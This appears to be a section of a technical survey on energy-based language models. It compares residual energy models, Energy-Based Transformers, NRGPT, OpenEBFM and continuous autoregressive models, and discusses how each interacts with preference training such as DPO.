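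Residual energy-based models avoid this by starting from an ordinary language model and multiplying its probability for a response by $\exp(-E)$. Deng and colleagues, who introduced them for text in 2020, train a classifier to tell real continuations from ones the language model wrote, and use its log-odds that a continuation is real as $-E$. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier's log-odds equal the log of the true probability divided by the language model's, which makes the partition function exactly 1.

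Suppose the language model writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, while the shares in real text are 70% and 30%. The classifier learns factors of about 0.78 for A and 3 for B, and multiplying the model's probabilities by these factors gives 70% and 30%. To sample, the program draws many responses from the language model, weights each by its factor, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.

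On continuations of news articles and books, this method had lower perplexity than the original language model, and human raters preferred its results. However, the program has to generate and score many responses for each one it uses. It also can't choose a response that the language model never generates. If the language model abstains once in a million responses, a sample of 100 will almost never include an abstention.

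The formula is that of the KL-penalized optimum with $-E$ in place of $r/\beta$, so a residual model is an ordinary language model with a reward model applied at decoding time.

### Energy inside the network

Newer designs use energy to improve an internal state and still produce text token by token. Gladstone and colleagues introduced Energy-Based Transformers in 2025. These models compute an energy for the context together with a candidate for the next token. They start with a random candidate and adjust it by gradient steps that lower the energy. Training compares only the end result with the real text, so it does not require computing the partition function. The models had under a billion parameters and needed about ten times the computation of an ordinary Transformer to reach the same perplexity.

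In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) make a smaller change. They construct an energy whose gradient has nearly the same form as a Transformer layer, so running the network amounts to descending that gradient. Every step has to use the same energy, so the model applies one layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. They prove that the energy eventually falls if the step sizes have a certain form, but say the settings with this property don't necessarily perform best. They compared the design with other Transformers that reuse one layer. It worked on Shakespeare's plays, nested arithmetic problems and web text, and may be slower to overfit.

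Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, using models called OpenEBFM. Each model starts with a random vector, takes one gradient step to lower the vector's energy given the context, and passes the result to an ordinary softmax output. The models had 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters and trained on up to 10 billion tokens from three web collections.

They did better than standard GPT models trained on the same number of tokens. For the largest models on one collection, average accuracy on 19 question sets was 44.7%, compared with 39.8% for the standard models. On a separate web collection, prediction error differed only slightly, at 0.93 against 0.94 bits per byte.

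Although the comparison used equal numbers of tokens, the new model needs more computation per token. It runs forward to compute the energy, backward to get the gradient and forward again to predict the token. Training then has to differentiate through the gradient step, which existing software can't easily spread over several processors. A standard model given the same computation might close the gap. Judging from the accuracy figures, the standard models also seem to have answered samples of at most 500 questions per set while the new ones answered the full sets, which adds some noise.

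The only loss in this training is the usual cross-entropy on the next token, so nothing makes the energy a reliable score of quality, and the network can use the energy step as extra computation. Pu and colleagues suggest that scoring whole sentences would make generation safer and easier to control, but they leave this to future work.

Despite its name, Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (2026) keeps the softmax and changes the training objective instead. It trains a model so that features of its own responses match those of reference responses. Any improvement it brings is therefore evidence about the objective.

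### Models with no token probabilities

Continuous autoregressive language models, which appeared in 2025, remove the vocabulary from the main network. A separate network compresses each group of four tokens into one vector, and the main network generates the next vector by turning random noise into a sample, without computing how probable that sample is. In the main comparison, a version with 371 million parameters roughly matched a standard Transformer with 281 million, using about 44% less training computation.

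Perplexity is undefined without probabilities, but some scores need only samples. The Brier score, for example, can be estimated by drawing two samples from the model, adding 1 for each that matches the correct answer, and subtracting 1 if they match each other. On average, this gives exactly $2p_y - \sum_j p_j^2$. Training works similarly but uses distances between vectors, rewarding samples that are close to the real one and far from each other.

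Several alignment training methods would no longer work as they stand. DPO and the KL penalty need the log-probabilities of responses, and standard reinforcement learning needs the gradients of those log-probabilities. A developer could still sample many responses and fine-tune on the best ones, or pass the gradient of a reward directly through the sampler. They could also still measure semantic confidence, which only requires counting how often sampled answers agree. But they could not enforce a ban by masking tokens, only by rejecting text after the model had produced it.

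Whole-response energy models fit DPO much better. Take a residual model whose language model is also the reference. Its log-ratio is $-E(x, y) - \log Z(x)$, so the DPO loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(E(x, y_l) - E(x, y_w))\big)$$

This is the loss for an ordinary reward model with reward $-\beta E$. Computing it doesn't require the partition function or token probabilities. Avoiding token probabilities might help with new wordings, because Razin and colleagues found that rewards from a separate head did better there than rewards from token probabilities.

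An energy-based model would not necessarily prevent likelihood displacement, because the loss still depends only on the difference in energy between the preferred and rejected responses. If training lowers the energy of some third response more than that of the preferred one, the preferred response can lose probability.

OpenEBFM models lie between these cases. Their token probabilities depend on a random starting vector, so the exact probability of a response is an average over many starting vectors. DPO would have to estimate this average or use the same starting vectors for the trained and reference models.

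### What the experiments measured

These experiments report no tests of calibration, abstention, suppression or preference learning for any design in the table. The closest measurements are consistency ratings and instruction-following scores.

| Design | Size and data | Compared with | Result | Cost | Alignment outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax (Peters and colleagues) | Small recurrent networks; word inflection | Softmax | Accuracy 93.2% → 94.6% | A new loss | None |
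| Entmax (Martins and colleagues) | 345 million; encyclopedia, books, dialogue | Top-p sampling | Engagement of stories 3.2 → 3.6 | Fine-tuning with a new loss | None (consistency 3.4 → 3.6) |
| Mixture of softmaxes (Yang and colleagues) | 22 to 113 million; news and encyclopedia text | Softmax at similar size | Perplexity 42.8 → 37.1 on the largest set | Training 2 to 3 times slower | None |
| Hashed tokens (Xue and colleagues) | 100 million to 3 billion; up to 100 billion tokens | Standard output layer | LAMBADA 30.4% → 35.3% at 1 billion | About twice the embedding parameters | None |
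| Copy-paste (Godey and Artzi) | 135 million to 1.7 billion; up to 200 billion tokens | Same hidden layers | Same loss 1.25 to 2 times sooner | About 3% more computation | None (instruction following 41.2% → 43.0%) |
| Residual energy model | Continuations of news and books | Its own language model | Lower perplexity, preferred by raters | Many samples per response | None |
| Energy-Based Transformer | Under 1 billion | Standard Transformer | Same perplexity | About 10 times the computation | None |
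| NRGPT (Dehmamy and colleagues) | Plays, arithmetic, web text | Transformers that reuse one layer | Workable on all three | One layer's weights for every step | None |
| OpenEBFM (Pu and colleagues) | 268 million to 1.03 billion; up to 10 billion tokens | GPT with equal tokens | Accuracy 39.8% → 44.7% | Extra passes, second derivatives | None |
| Continuous autoregressive model | 371 million; groups of four tokens | Transformer with 281 million | Roughly equal quality, 44% less training computation | No token probabilities | None |

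Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Godey and Artzi released checkpoints of copy-paste and standard models that share their hidden layers and training data. Giving both the same preference training, and measuring their calibration before and after, would show whether the output layer makes a difference.

### The case for energy-based models

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who co-wrote a well-known tutorial on energy-based learning in 2006, argues that generating text one token at a time is inherently unreliable. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the response outside the set of good answers. The probability that a response of $n$ tokens stays inside is then

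$$(1 - e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token answer has a 0.7% chance of containing no errors. LeCun proposes scoring complete answers and searching for one with low energy, instead of generating an answer token by token. This lets a system spend more computation on harder problems. Dehmamy and colleagues argue that explicit energies should also make alignment easier, because a developer can add a term that penalizes unwanted outputs.

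The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. Neither assumption holds for models that check and correct their own reasoning. A more basic objection is that, as Blondel and colleagues proved, every energy-based model over responses of bounded length has an equivalent autoregressive model, which gives each response exactly the same probability and therefore makes the same errors. Adding a penalty to the energy also produces the same distribution as subtracting it from the reward in KL-penalized training. So in principle, the choice between the two kinds of model limits neither reliability nor alignment.

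One form may still be much easier to learn or compute than the other. Judging a complete answer is often easier than writing one. In the earlier experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, a model recognized nearly all valid routes but could not produce one. A system that scores complete answers and searches for the best one could exploit this difference, but so can an ordinary language model if a reward model picks the best of its samples.
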